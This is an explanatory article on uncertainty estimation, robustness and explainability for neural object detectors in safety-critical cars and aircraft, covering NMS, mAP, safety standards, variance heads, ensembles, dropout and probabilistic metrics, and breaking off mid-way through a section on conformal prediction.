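# Uncertainty, explainability and robustness of object detectors in critical systems

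## What an object detector outputs and what a critical system requires

An object detector is a neural network that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a box, a class label such as "person" or "runway", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors for automatic braking, and aviation companies are trying them out for finding runways and other aircraft.

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or major damage. Many engineers who work on such systems argue that an object detector needs more than benchmark accuracy. They also want it to output how uncertain it is, to withstand degraded or manipulated images, and to produce outputs that people can explain. Judging that argument requires knowing both what a detector outputs and what a critical system requires, which come from engineering traditions with little in common.

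### From an image to a list of boxes

Take one image from a car's camera at dusk. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, half hidden behind a parked van.

A detector first produces far more boxes than there are objects. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. In its conventional mode, the network outputs 8,400 candidates for a 640 × 640 pixel image, one for each cell of three grids measuring 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. Each candidate has four numbers for the box and one score for each class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs used as the standard benchmark, that makes 84 numbers per candidate and about 700,000 for the image.

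Nearly all of these candidates lie on background. A confidence threshold, say 0.25, discards every candidate whose best class score is below it. Perhaps a dozen boxes survive around the pedestrian, because several neighbouring cells produce a box for the same head and shoulders.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 when the boxes coincide. Suppose two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

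Those two boxes might be duplicates, or they might be two people standing close together, and NMS cannot distinguish the two cases. An NMS threshold of 0.5 removes one of the two people from the output, while a threshold of 0.7 keeps both but also keeps more duplicates. *YOLO26* (2025), a review of the same model, lists this threshold among the settings that engineers have to tune by hand. The network's newer mode avoids NMS and outputs at most 300 detections directly, but Jocher and colleagues report that the older mode is typically slightly more accurate.

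For the dusk scene, the final list might contain a car with a score of 0.97 and a person with a score of 0.62, each with a box. If the pedestrian had scored 0.2, the list would omit them, and the braking software would receive the same data as if nobody were there.

### What the standard accuracy score measures

Mean average precision (mAP) is the most common metric for comparing detectors, according to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021). Its calculation needs a test set in which people have drawn the true boxes. For one class, a program sorts all detections by score and works down the list, pairing each detection with an unclaimed true box if their IoU reaches a set threshold. A paired detection is a true positive (TP), an unpaired one is a false positive (FP), and a true box left over at the end is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

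- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.

Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector returns four boxes. Ranked by score, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct. As each box is counted in that order, precision is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and recall is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how the COCO benchmark turns these values into a score. At each of 101 evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1, COCO takes the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher, or zero if the detector never reaches that recall. It then averages these 101 values, which gives about 0.69 in this example. COCO averages again over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The five sizes of YOLO26 score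 between 40.9 and 57.5 on this scale, where 100 is perfect.

A detector's mAP can hide errors that matter for safety. *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection*, an article from Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems, criticises mAP for counting a box that barely passes the IoU threshold as much as a perfect one. For example, if a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and the box covers only the top 51 pixels, down to about the waist, the IoU is 0.51 and the box is a true positive at a threshold of 0.5. A car that estimated distance from the bottom edge of this box would place the pedestrian too far away. The criticism applies fully to PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with a single threshold of 0.5, but less to COCO, where the same box passes at only one of the ten thresholds.

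Averaging does not remove mAP's other weaknesses. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) constructed three hypothetical detectors with the same average precision of 0.5. One found half the objects and made no false detections, another found every object but added a near-duplicate of each, and the third fell somewhere between. Missing a pedestrian is much more dangerous than detecting the same one twice. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 0.01 leaves mAP unchanged, so mAP does not measure whether a score of 0.9 means anything like a 90% chance of being correct.

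mAP also doesn't determine where to set the confidence threshold. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-segmentation models, searches candidate thresholds for the one with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, which is an odd choice for a braking system, where the two errors have different consequences. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that average precision is for comparing algorithms and gives limited information about a particular configuration's absolute performance.

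### Uncertainty, robustness and explainability in one scene

The pedestrian behind the van illustrates most of the terms used in the safety debate. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers on certifying machine-learning systems, mainly for transport, and its definitions are a good guide.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. The van hides the pedestrian's legs, so the image does not show where the lower edge of the box belongs, and more training images would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. If the training images show mostly daylight, many different networks would fit them equally well and still give different predictions for this scene. More images taken at dusk would reduce these differences. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix, since low light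 also makes the camera image noisier.

A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among detections that scored about 0.6 at dusk, the scores are calibrated if about 60% are real pedestrians and overconfident if only 40% are. Calibration describes groups of detections, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular box with a score of 0.62 is correct. Calibration is less clearly defined for box coordinates, for which Tambon and colleagues found several competing definitions.

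A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used and the data the system receives in operation, as when a detector developed on daytime footage is used in the evening. An out-of-distribution input is a more drastic case, of a kind the development data did not cover at all, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress when no training image contains anything similar.

Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct on degraded, changed or manipulated inputs. If a detector still draws the pedestrian's box when there is rain on the lens, it is robust to that much rain. The extreme case is the adversarial example, an image that an attacker has altered. For a network *f* that assigns labels to images, Tambon and colleagues define it as an altered version x̃ of an input x, with ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ δ and f(x̃) ≠ f(x), where δ is too small for a person to notice the change. For a detector,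 the changed output could be a missing pedestrian box.

Explainability means giving a particular person information that lets them understand why a system produced an output. An engineer, for example, might ask for a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to a "person" score. If the bright area is on the head and shoulders, the score appears to be based on the person, as it should be. If it is on the edge of a nearby van, the score may be high because people often stood next to vans in the training images.

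### How engineers build critical systems

Aircraft and car engineers start by identifying what could go wrong. For each hazard, they determine how bad it would be and how rare it must be, then derive the requirements for each component.

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions by severity, with major, hazardous and catastrophic at the upper end, and covers how to calculate their average probability per flight hour. According to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European rules for large aeroplanes set the limit for a catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. Engineers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. Another Sassofia article (2024) explains that "extremely improbable", the term that goes with the 10⁻⁹ limit, means that nobody expects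 the event to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, so dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

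A camera that delivers 30 images a second delivers 108,000 an hour, so a detector that missed a pedestrian in one image in a million would do so about every nine hours. This comparison is crude, because a car can tolerate one missed image if the pedestrian is detected in the next, and because misses tend to cluster when successive images look alike. Even so, a benchmark score and a failure rate per hour measure different things, and no fixed factor converts one into the other.

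In aviation, the design assurance level (DAL) of software determines how much evidence its developer must produce. Level A applies to software whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B to hazardous effects, C to major effects, D to minor effects, and E to software with no effect on safety. The developer does not have to provide a failure probability, because code does not wear out and either contains a fault or does not.

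Cars have a similar scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the standard ISO 26262. Part 3 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), places the hazard analysis in the concept phase. The level depends on severity, exposure (how much of the time the hazard could arise) and controllability, which EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* describes as the likelihood that a typical driver can act to prevent injury. The standard combines the three using tables of classes, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, although EE World Online's article presents the level as their product. Level D is the most demanding and A the least, with ordinary quality management below A. ISO 26262 sets no precise failure probabilities, and the US transport department's Volpe Center lists this separation of risk level from failure rate among the standard's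 strengths.

An ASIL therefore applies to a hazard in a particular vehicle. The same detector could have to meet a lower ASIL in a car whose driver is watching the road than in a driverless car, where nobody can control the hazard.

ISO 26262 also has a gap where detectors are weak. According to its 2012 guideline part, ISO's *Road vehicles*, the standard addresses malfunctions but not nominal performance. It therefore doesn't address a detector that misses a pedestrian at dusk while every chip and line of code works as specified.

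The deeper difficulty is tracing a detector's behavior back to its requirements. In conventional critical software, developers link each requirement to the design, the design to lines of code, and each line to tests. For the most critical code, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, also requires tests to exercise the conditions that contribute to each decision. Tambon and colleagues give the example of computing a sine. A programmer writes a loop that adds up the terms of a known series, and a reviewer can check every step. A neural network instead learns an approximation from examples, so its logic is in numerical weights set by training rather than in code written by a programmer.

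The behaviour that matters depends on the network's weights, so tracing the code that runs the network would reveal almost nothing about how it handles pedestrians. That code is easy to trace because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions with few branches, and a handful of images might exercise all of it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives three reasons why older methods do not carry over to neural networks. The network has no intermediate variables with a readable meaning, such as "leg" or "distance", that a reviewer could compare with known facts. It has millions of intermediate values, so enumerating the possible paths through the computation is infeasible. Training is a partly random search, so proofs that it finds the best solution generally do not apply. The European aviation regulator EASA has been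 developing a substitute called learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give evidence that a learned model meets its requirements.

### The argument for three properties

Fraunhofer argues for looking beyond accuracy. Deep networks achieve impressive results on benchmark datasets but do worse in real applications, particularly safety-critical ones, because training to excel on one dataset tends to produce overconfident predictions and networks that often fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Most software frameworks offer no proper measure of uncertainty, so developers fall back on the confidence score. Fraunhofer links the safe use of networks in critical systems to research on uncertainty, explainability and robustness.

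*Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Object Detectors in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018) reports that leading detectors of the time could give high confidence to objects that were not there. Tambon and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that one common type of network produces overconfident scores on some inputs far from its training data. That proof concerns image classifiers and does not automatically apply to a detector that calculates its scores differently.

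People draw two conclusions from this premise. The first is that a detector needs uncertainty estimates, robustness and explainability to be safe enough for a critical system. The second is that these three properties are sufficient.

A single safe system that lacked one of the three properties would refute the claim that all three are necessary. For example, if a radar stops the car for any solid object in its path, a poor uncertainty estimate from the camera's detector may make the ride less comfortable without causing any deaths. Explainability seems the hardest of the three to defend as necessary, since a heat map does not control the car. Its defenders can reply that engineers need it earlier, while they are still building the system. Tambon and colleagues describe a detector for electric charging posts whose heat maps showed that the network relied heavily on pedestrians in the background.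 Its developers corrected this with training images of pedestrians and no post. This example shows that explainability is useful for finding faults during development, but not that it is necessary for safety.

Sufficiency is harder to defend, and neither Fraunhofer nor Tambon and colleagues assert it. The 2021 review adds a further need, verification, which means checking a finished model against its specification. As a counterexample to sufficiency, a detector that gives every box a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it may still miss half of all pedestrians. Calibration counts only the boxes that a detector outputs, so it doesn't include the pedestrians it missed.

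The properties can also conflict. Robust networks need more capacity, which makes them harder to interpret. Inputs that are both unfamiliar and adversarial can fool checks designed for only one of these problems. Researchers have mostly studied the properties separately. Only 14 of the 217 papers in the review proposed a direct route to certification, and only about a fifth of the datasets came from driving or aviation.

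There are five views on what makes a detector safe to deploy. Supporters of probabilistic detectors want the network itself to output a probability distribution over the box and the class instead of single values. Supporters of conformal prediction leave the trained network unchanged and use a calibration set of held-out labelled images to widen its outputs until they contain the truth at a chosen rate. Robustness researchers test detectors on degraded and manipulated images, or try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Explainability researchers want engineers, operators and accident investigators to be able to find out why the detector did or did not report an object. System engineers expect the detector to fail sometimes, so they rely on safeguards around it. An operational design domain states the weather, light and locations in which the system is meant to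 work, and runtime monitors check the detector's inputs or outputs and can reject them.

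## The case for detectors that estimate their own uncertainty

The planner, the software that decides when a vehicle brakes or steers, can slow down for an uncertain pedestrian detection only if the detector outputs that uncertainty, and an ordinary detector outputs very little. Its confidence score reflects uncertainty about whether a person is there, but a threshold then reduces the score to a yes or no. The planner receives the person's location as four box coordinates, with no estimate of their error.

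The position of a box can matter as much as its label. Suppose the car estimates the distance to the pedestrian behind the van from the lower edge of the box. On a flat road, with a camera 1.5 metres above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an edge 100 pixels below the horizon means a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 100 = 15 metres. But the van hides the pedestrian's feet, and if the edge should be 16 pixels lower, the distance is 12.9 metres. A planner that receives only the box will brake for 15 metres. If it also receives a standard deviation of 8 pixels for the edge, it can allow for two standard deviations and brake for 12.9 metres, without applying the same margin to a pedestrian in full view.

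The confidence score is a poor substitute for an uncertainty estimate. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) points out that classifying an object and locating it are different tasks, so a high class score does not guarantee an accurate box. *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) shows a COCO image with two overlapping boxes around a train. The box that scored 0.99 had its left edge in the wrong place, and the box that scored 0.35 was a more reliable guide to the train's location. NMS keeps the 0.99 box and deletes the other.

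Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, suggests that a planner could slow the vehicle or keep a larger distance when confidence is low. Engineers can also write requirements in terms of uncertainty. For example, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, describe a requirement that software should not mark up a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. They divide methods for estimating uncertainty into networks that output it directly, which mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, and methods that compare several versions of a network, which mostly capture epistemic uncertainty.

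### Training a network to output a variance

The cheapest method is a variance head, a few extra outputs that give a variance σ² for each box coordinate alongside the predicted value μ. Training data contain true boxes but no true variances, so the network has to learn σ from its own errors. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, makes this possible:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

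Here y is the true coordinate. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a bell curve with centre μ and width σ assigns to y.

Suppose the lower edge of the box is 8 pixels off. With σ = 2, the loss is 64/8 + ½ log 4, or about 8.7. With σ = 8, it is 64/128 + ½ log 64, or about 2.6. Training therefore pushes σ up on images like this one. The second term keeps σ from growing forever, since the loss is back up to 3.5 at σ = 32. For a known error, the loss is lowest when σ equals the error. On a new image the error is unknown, so the loss is lowest on average when σ matches the typical error on similar-looking images, which is large when a pedestrian's feet are hidden and small when the pedestrian is in the open.

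He and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They treat the prediction as a bell curve and the true coordinate as a spike of zero width, then minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Dropping the terms that training cannot change leaves the loss above. Their network outputs log σ² rather than σ, because dividing by a tiny σ early in training can make the weight updates explode. For large errors, they also replace the squared error with something close to the absolute error.

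Even before anyone used the variances, this KL loss raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, from 23.6 to 26.4 on COCO. One likely reason is that the loss reduces the influence of ambiguous labels. The gradient that corrects μ is the error divided by σ², so for the same error the correction is 16 times weaker at σ = 8 than at σ = 2. This helps when an annotator drew the box carelessly, but it also weakens the correction when the box is right and the pedestrian is just hard to see, which is the kind of case that matters most.

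The loss also treats the two ways of getting σ wrong very differently. For an 8-pixel error, σ = 2 costs 6.1 more than σ = 8. For a 1-pixel error, σ = 8 costs only 1.3 more than σ = 2. A network that is unsure which case it faces therefore does better by choosing the larger σ. Ali Harakeh and Steven Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, found that training detectors with this loss can produce wide distributions whether or not the predicted box is correct. They proposed training with the energy score instead:

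ES = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent random draws from the predicted distribution, and E is the average over draws. For the same two errors, the penalty is about 2.1 for wrongly choosing the narrow σ and about 1.3 for wrongly choosing the wide σ, a much more even balance. They reported narrower and better calibrated distributions with this score.

*Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) added variance outputs to a fast one-stage detector and used them to decide which boxes to keep. The rule multiplies the score for an object being present, the class score, and one minus the average uncertainty of the box coordinates. On the driving datasets KITTI and BDD, false positives fell by about 41%. True positives rose by 7.3% on KITTI and 4.3% on BDD, and mAP rose by 3.09 and 3.5 points respectively.

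These are good results, but the rule does not do what the planner argument calls for. For a pedestrian with an object score of 0.8, a class score of 0.9 and a box uncertainty of 0.7, the product falls from 0.72 to 0.22. A threshold of 0.25 then deletes the box, so the planner never receives the doubtful pedestrian. True positives rose overall in the tests, so the rule caused no net loss of objects there, but a safety engineer would want to know which objects it removed.

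Fraunhofer's article on uncertainty describes a more direct test of whether variance is informative. Researchers trained two versions of EfficientDet-D0, a small detector, on KITTI: one standard and one with the KL loss. They compared each predicted box with the true box and plotted the IoU against the confidence score for the standard version and against the variance for the KL version. High variance went with low IoU, and this correlation was stronger than the one between confidence and IoU. Many accurate boxes had high confidence, but the remaining boxes' scores were spread almost evenly, so a middling score indicated little about how well the box fitted.

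The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a planner should not judge a box's position by its confidence score. The two networks compared were trained differently, and only the variance was trained on box error, which gave it an advantage over the class score. The experiment also does not address missed objects, because a pedestrian with no box has no variance.

### Comparing several predictions for one image

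A variance head is itself part of a trained network, and it can output a small σ for something the training images never covered. Epistemic uncertainty calls for a different approach. In Bayesian terms, many settings of the weights W are compatible with the training data D, and a prediction should average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Nobody can compute this integral for a modern detector, so engineers average the predictions of a few networks instead. The training data presumably determined the prediction if the networks agree, and left it open if they disagree.

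A deep ensemble is built by training the same network design several times from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, normally to stop it from memorising the data, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this in operation. Running the same image through the network 20 times then gives 20 slightly different predictions. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) compares dropout with two related methods: DropBlock, which switches off connected patches of the network's internal representation of the image, and stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers.

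An engineer can't add these methods to a finished detector without retraining it. Müller and colleagues retrained the modified layers of two of their detectors for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). With minimal retraining, the networks tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

Classifying a whole image this way is easy, because one can average the class probabilities. A detector returns a list of boxes on every pass, and the lists differ in length and order. A program has to work out which boxes belong to the same pedestrian before it can measure any disagreement. Yang and colleagues do it like this:

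1. Put the boxes from all passes in one list and sort them by confidence.
2. Take the next box. If its label matches that of an existing cluster and its IoU with that cluster is above 0.7, add it to the cluster. Otherwise start a new cluster with it.
3. Average the boxes in each cluster, giving somewhat more weight to confident ones, and use their spread as the uncertainty of the position.
4. Take the highest score in the cluster and multiply it by the share of passes that found the object.

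If a detector has a variance head and also makes repeated passes, the variances from the two can be added. Suppose five passes place the top edge at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 pixels, and the variance head gives an average variance of 9, which is the aleatoric share. The five positions have a variance of 2, which is the epistemic share. The total variance is 11, so the standard deviation is 3.3 pixels.

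The merging rule has a large effect. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) tested combinations of overlap measures, label measures and clustering methods, and found that a weak combination can damage both the detections and the uncertainty estimates. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) keeps the most confident box in each cluster instead of the average. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which applies a similar idea to laser scans, uses the average because Roza and his co-authors had found it worked best overall. It also drops any cluster that half or fewer of the outputs support.

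Using a majority rule is a safety decision, because it deletes a pedestrian behind a van if only two passes out of five find them. Yang and colleagues' rule keeps the box but reduces a top score of 0.6 to 0.6 × 2/5 = 0.24, which a threshold of 0.25 then removes. To benefit from this sort of disagreement, which the method is supposed to reveal, the planner needs a lower threshold or a separate list of doubtful objects.

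### Fusing overlapping boxes

He et al. use the boxes that NMS discards to improve the one that survives. Their variance voting moves each edge of the surviving box towards the same edge in its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that overlap it closely and have a small predicted standard deviation (σ). Together with a gentler form of NMS, this raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 26.4 to 29.1.

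Harakeh, Waslander and a colleague developed BayesOD, which treats overlapping boxes as several measurements of one object and fuses them. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) describes BayesOD as replacing non-maximum suppression with Bayesian inference and combining this with dropout to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together.

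*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) derives a simple version of such fusion for detections from different kinds of camera. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, whose centre and variance are:

μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If one box has its left edge at 100 pixels with σ = 2 and another has it at 108 with σ = 4, the fused edge is at 101.6 with σ = 1.8. The more certain box gets more weight, and the fused estimate is more certain than either original estimate.

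That last property is only justified if the errors are independent. The errors of an ordinary camera and a thermal camera can be fairly close to independent, but those of neighbouring cells in one network are not, because the cells process the same pixels. If ten near-identical boxes each have σ = 4, the formula gives a fused σ of 1.3, although the ten boxes contain hardly more information than one. A detector that fuses its own duplicates by plain multiplication will tend to be overconfident about large, clearly visible objects, which produce the most duplicates.

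### Gradients and discarded boxes as evidence

Other methods leave the detector's outputs unchanged and estimate from side information how far to trust them. Riedlinger and colleagues use gradients. During training, the gradient of the loss shows how strongly each weight should change to correct an error. In operation there is no true box to compare with, so their method temporarily treats the detector's own output as the truth:

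1. Choose one output box and pretend that it is the correct answer.
2. Collect the raw candidate boxes for the same object and compute the loss between them and the chosen box.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for selected layers.
4. Summarise the gradient in a few numbers, such as its length, mean, minimum and maximum.

The gradient is small when the candidates agree with the final box, and large when they are scattered or their class scores don't clearly favor one class. The method uses only candidates for the same object because the loss would otherwise count every other correct box in the image as an error.

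MetaDetect, an earlier method that Riedlinger and colleagues use for comparison, is simpler. It calculates statistics from the boxes that NMS removed. In both cases, a small second model then learns from labelled images how these numbers relate to correctness. This model can estimate either the probability that a box is a true positive or the box's IoU.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested how well each kind of information separated correct boxes from false ones, using Faster R-CNN on KITTI. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct box ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The ordinary confidence score reached 0.979, dropout 0.934 and gradients 0.992. Compared with the confidence score, gradients cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.1% to 0.8%. Dropout did worse than the confidence score, which the detector already provides, so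 a more elaborate estimate is not necessarily better. Confidence did very well here at separating real objects from false alarms, but it did badly in Fraunhofer's experiment at predicting the fit of a box.

### Evidential outputs

Evidential methods are designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass. For the class label, the network outputs a positive number α for each class, and together these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The probability of a class is its α divided by the total, which is called the strength. If α is 6 for "person" and 4 for "post", the probability of a person is 0.6 and the strength is 10. If the values are 600 and 400, the probability is still 0.6, but the strength is 1,000. A low strength is supposed to mean that the network has little evidence about the class, while a high strength with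 probabilities this close is supposed to mean that it has plenty of evidence and the image is ambiguous.

Hammam built a layer of this kind for driving images from a single front-facing camera and used its strength to flag objects unlike those in the training data. He reports fewer overconfident errors and no loss of accuracy on familiar data. His networks perform segmentation, so they label individual pixels and outline objects rather than mainly predicting boxes. Evidential regression is a counterpart for box coordinates, and Sicking and colleagues list it among the direct methods.

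No training image comes with a label for how much evidence it provides. The network has to learn the strength of that evidence from examples that show only the right answer, so the choice of loss largely determines what the strength means.

### Measuring a box that comes with doubt

Ordinary mAP ignores σ, so researchers needed another metric to compare these methods. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) gives every matched detection two scores between 0 and 1. Label quality is the probability that the detector assigned to the true class. Spatial quality rates the probabilities it assigned to individual pixels, and Fraunhofer notes that it heavily penalizes confidently claiming a pixel outside the object.

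*Probabilistic Object Detection*, which defined PDQ, combines label quality and spatial quality as a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A pedestrian with a label quality of 0.62 and a spatial quality of 0.40 scores √0.248, or about 0.50. If either quality is zero, the combined score is zero. PDQ is the sum of these scores over all matched detections, divided by the total number of true positives, false positives and false negatives. One pedestrian detected with a score of 0.50, one missed pedestrian and one false alarm give a PDQ of 0.50/3, or about 0.17.

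Yang and colleagues used PDQ to test uncertainty methods on detection transformers (DETR). These detectors avoid NMS. They contain an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, in which a fixed set of learned "queries" each pick out at most one object. A common training technique uses several groups of queries and discards all but one afterwards. GroupEnsemble keeps five groups and runs them side by side through the decoder, while a mask stops them from exchanging information. Each group returns a complete list of objects, and the spread between the lists gives the uncertainty. On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, the results were as follows, with PDQ and mAP on a scale up to 100:

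| Method | PDQ | mAP | Decoder time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, no added uncertainty | 9.4 | 37.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout, five samples in parallel | 18.9 | 38.5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble of five decoders | 19.3 | 38.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 38.7 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 39.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

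All the uncertainty methods roughly doubled PDQ, while mAP barely changed. The doubling is less impressive than it looks because a plain box assigns full certainty to every pixel inside its border. PDQ therefore penalizes even slight border errors, and almost any reasonable margin would raise the score. Giving every plain box the same fixed margin would have made a fairer baseline. Going from one group to three raised PDQ from 9.4 to 17.5, while going from three to nine added only 2.2, which also suggests that much of the gain comes from having some spread at all.

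The merging rule mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the same five groups, using the highest score in each cluster gave a PDQ of 15.9, and scaling that score by the share of groups raised PDQ to 18.8. That difference of 2.9 is larger than the gap between the best and worst uncertainty methods in the table. The ensemble was weaker than it could have been because its five members shared one encoder. It tied with the combined method on PDQ on COCO and had the best calibration on all the datasets.

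Müller and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates rank errors correctly in another transformer-based detector, RT-DETRx, on COCO. They removed the most uncertain detections step by step and averaged the precision of those that remained. With the same layers, drop rates and thresholds, and 20 passes each, stochastic depth scored 0.784 and dropout 0.726, but dropout had the higher mAP, 48.4 against 46.3. DropBlock ranked errors best at 0.813, but its mAP was only 42.0. The paper's example images suggest this is because DropBlock made fewer false detections, partly by suppressing some real cars. Precision does not count missed objects, so the ranking score does not account for those cars.

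In *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, Mielke (2025) tested ensembles and dropout in YOLOv8 on COCO images with added noise, blur and weather effects. Ensembles were more robust and gave better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, while dropout worked only at high rates in the final part of the network. Together with Yang and colleagues' calibration results, this makes ensembles the quality benchmark for other methods.

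### The cost of repeated passes

Even a good uncertainty estimate is of little use if it comes too late. Müller and colleagues state that the running time of their methods grows in proportion to the number of passes, and most of their best configurations used 20. A detector that handles 42 images a second, as Gaussian YOLOv3 does, would need nearly half a second to run 20 complete passes in sequence, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than six metres in that time. Müller and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for offline analysis but a problem for real-time use.

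Some methods repeat only part of the computation. Yang and colleagues ran the encoder once and repeated only the decoder, in parallel. On their hardware, this added 7.7 milliseconds per image for five dropout samples or five query groups, compared with 42.7 milliseconds for five separate decoders run in sequence. These times exclude merging the boxes afterwards. Gradient-based methods offer no obvious saving. Riedlinger and colleagues calculate that these methods need about as many arithmetic operations as dropout, and the gradients for different layers have to be computed one after another.

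Variance heads add almost no computation. He and colleagues measured 101 milliseconds per image with their method and 99 without it, and Choi and colleagues reported a 0.04% increase in arithmetic. Computation alone is therefore a reason to reject large ensembles and long dropout runs, but not variance heads.

He et al. measured their published times on a desktop graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, and Yang et al. measured theirs on a workstation card, the A6000. A vehicle's embedded computer has less memory and fewer parallel units, so running five query groups in parallel may save less time there. The hardware matters much less for variance heads, because they add only 0.04% more arithmetic, which is a small increase on any chip.

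Methods that need little computation miss most of the epistemic uncertainty, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) prefer a learned variance for real-time driving. They argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data and models improve, so it is a weaker indicator of how difficult a particular object is. Aleatoric uncertainty remains useful even in a well-trained model, and earlier work by Kassem Sbeyti found that it tracks occlusion, distance and image quality. Ries and colleagues add that the raw variances are usually miscalibrated and need correction afterwards.

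Hammam takes the opposite view and concentrates on epistemic uncertainty, because a car on the road will meet things its training images did not contain. Ries and colleagues have the better argument for the pedestrian half hidden by a van, since the training data probably include many such scenes and the information is missing from the image itself. But a variance head has no comparable examples from which to learn a suitable σ for a pedestrian carrying a mattress. An engineer who needs both kinds of estimate could combine a variance head with a few parallel samples in the last layers, which would add some milliseconds and require justifying a merging rule.

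## The case for statistical guarantees added after training

A variance head learns its σ from the training images, and nothing ensures that an interval of two standard deviations will contain the true edge of a box at any particular rate on the road. Supporters of conformal prediction therefore measure the finished detector's box errors on the held-out calibration set and widen every later box by a margin based on those errors, rather than relying on the network's own estimate.

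Statistical guarantees added after training work with any detector and do not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. They hold even with a limited number of images. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with theoretical bounds on the errors of neural networks, which are often too loose for industry to use.

### From one edge to a whole box

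Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration pedestrians and wants a margin that covers the true lower edge of a new pedestrian at least 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the usual version for detectors, finds it like this:

1. Run the detector on the calibration images. For each pedestrian, record how many pixels the true lower edge is below the predicted one. This number, the score, is negative if the box already reaches far enough.
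2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
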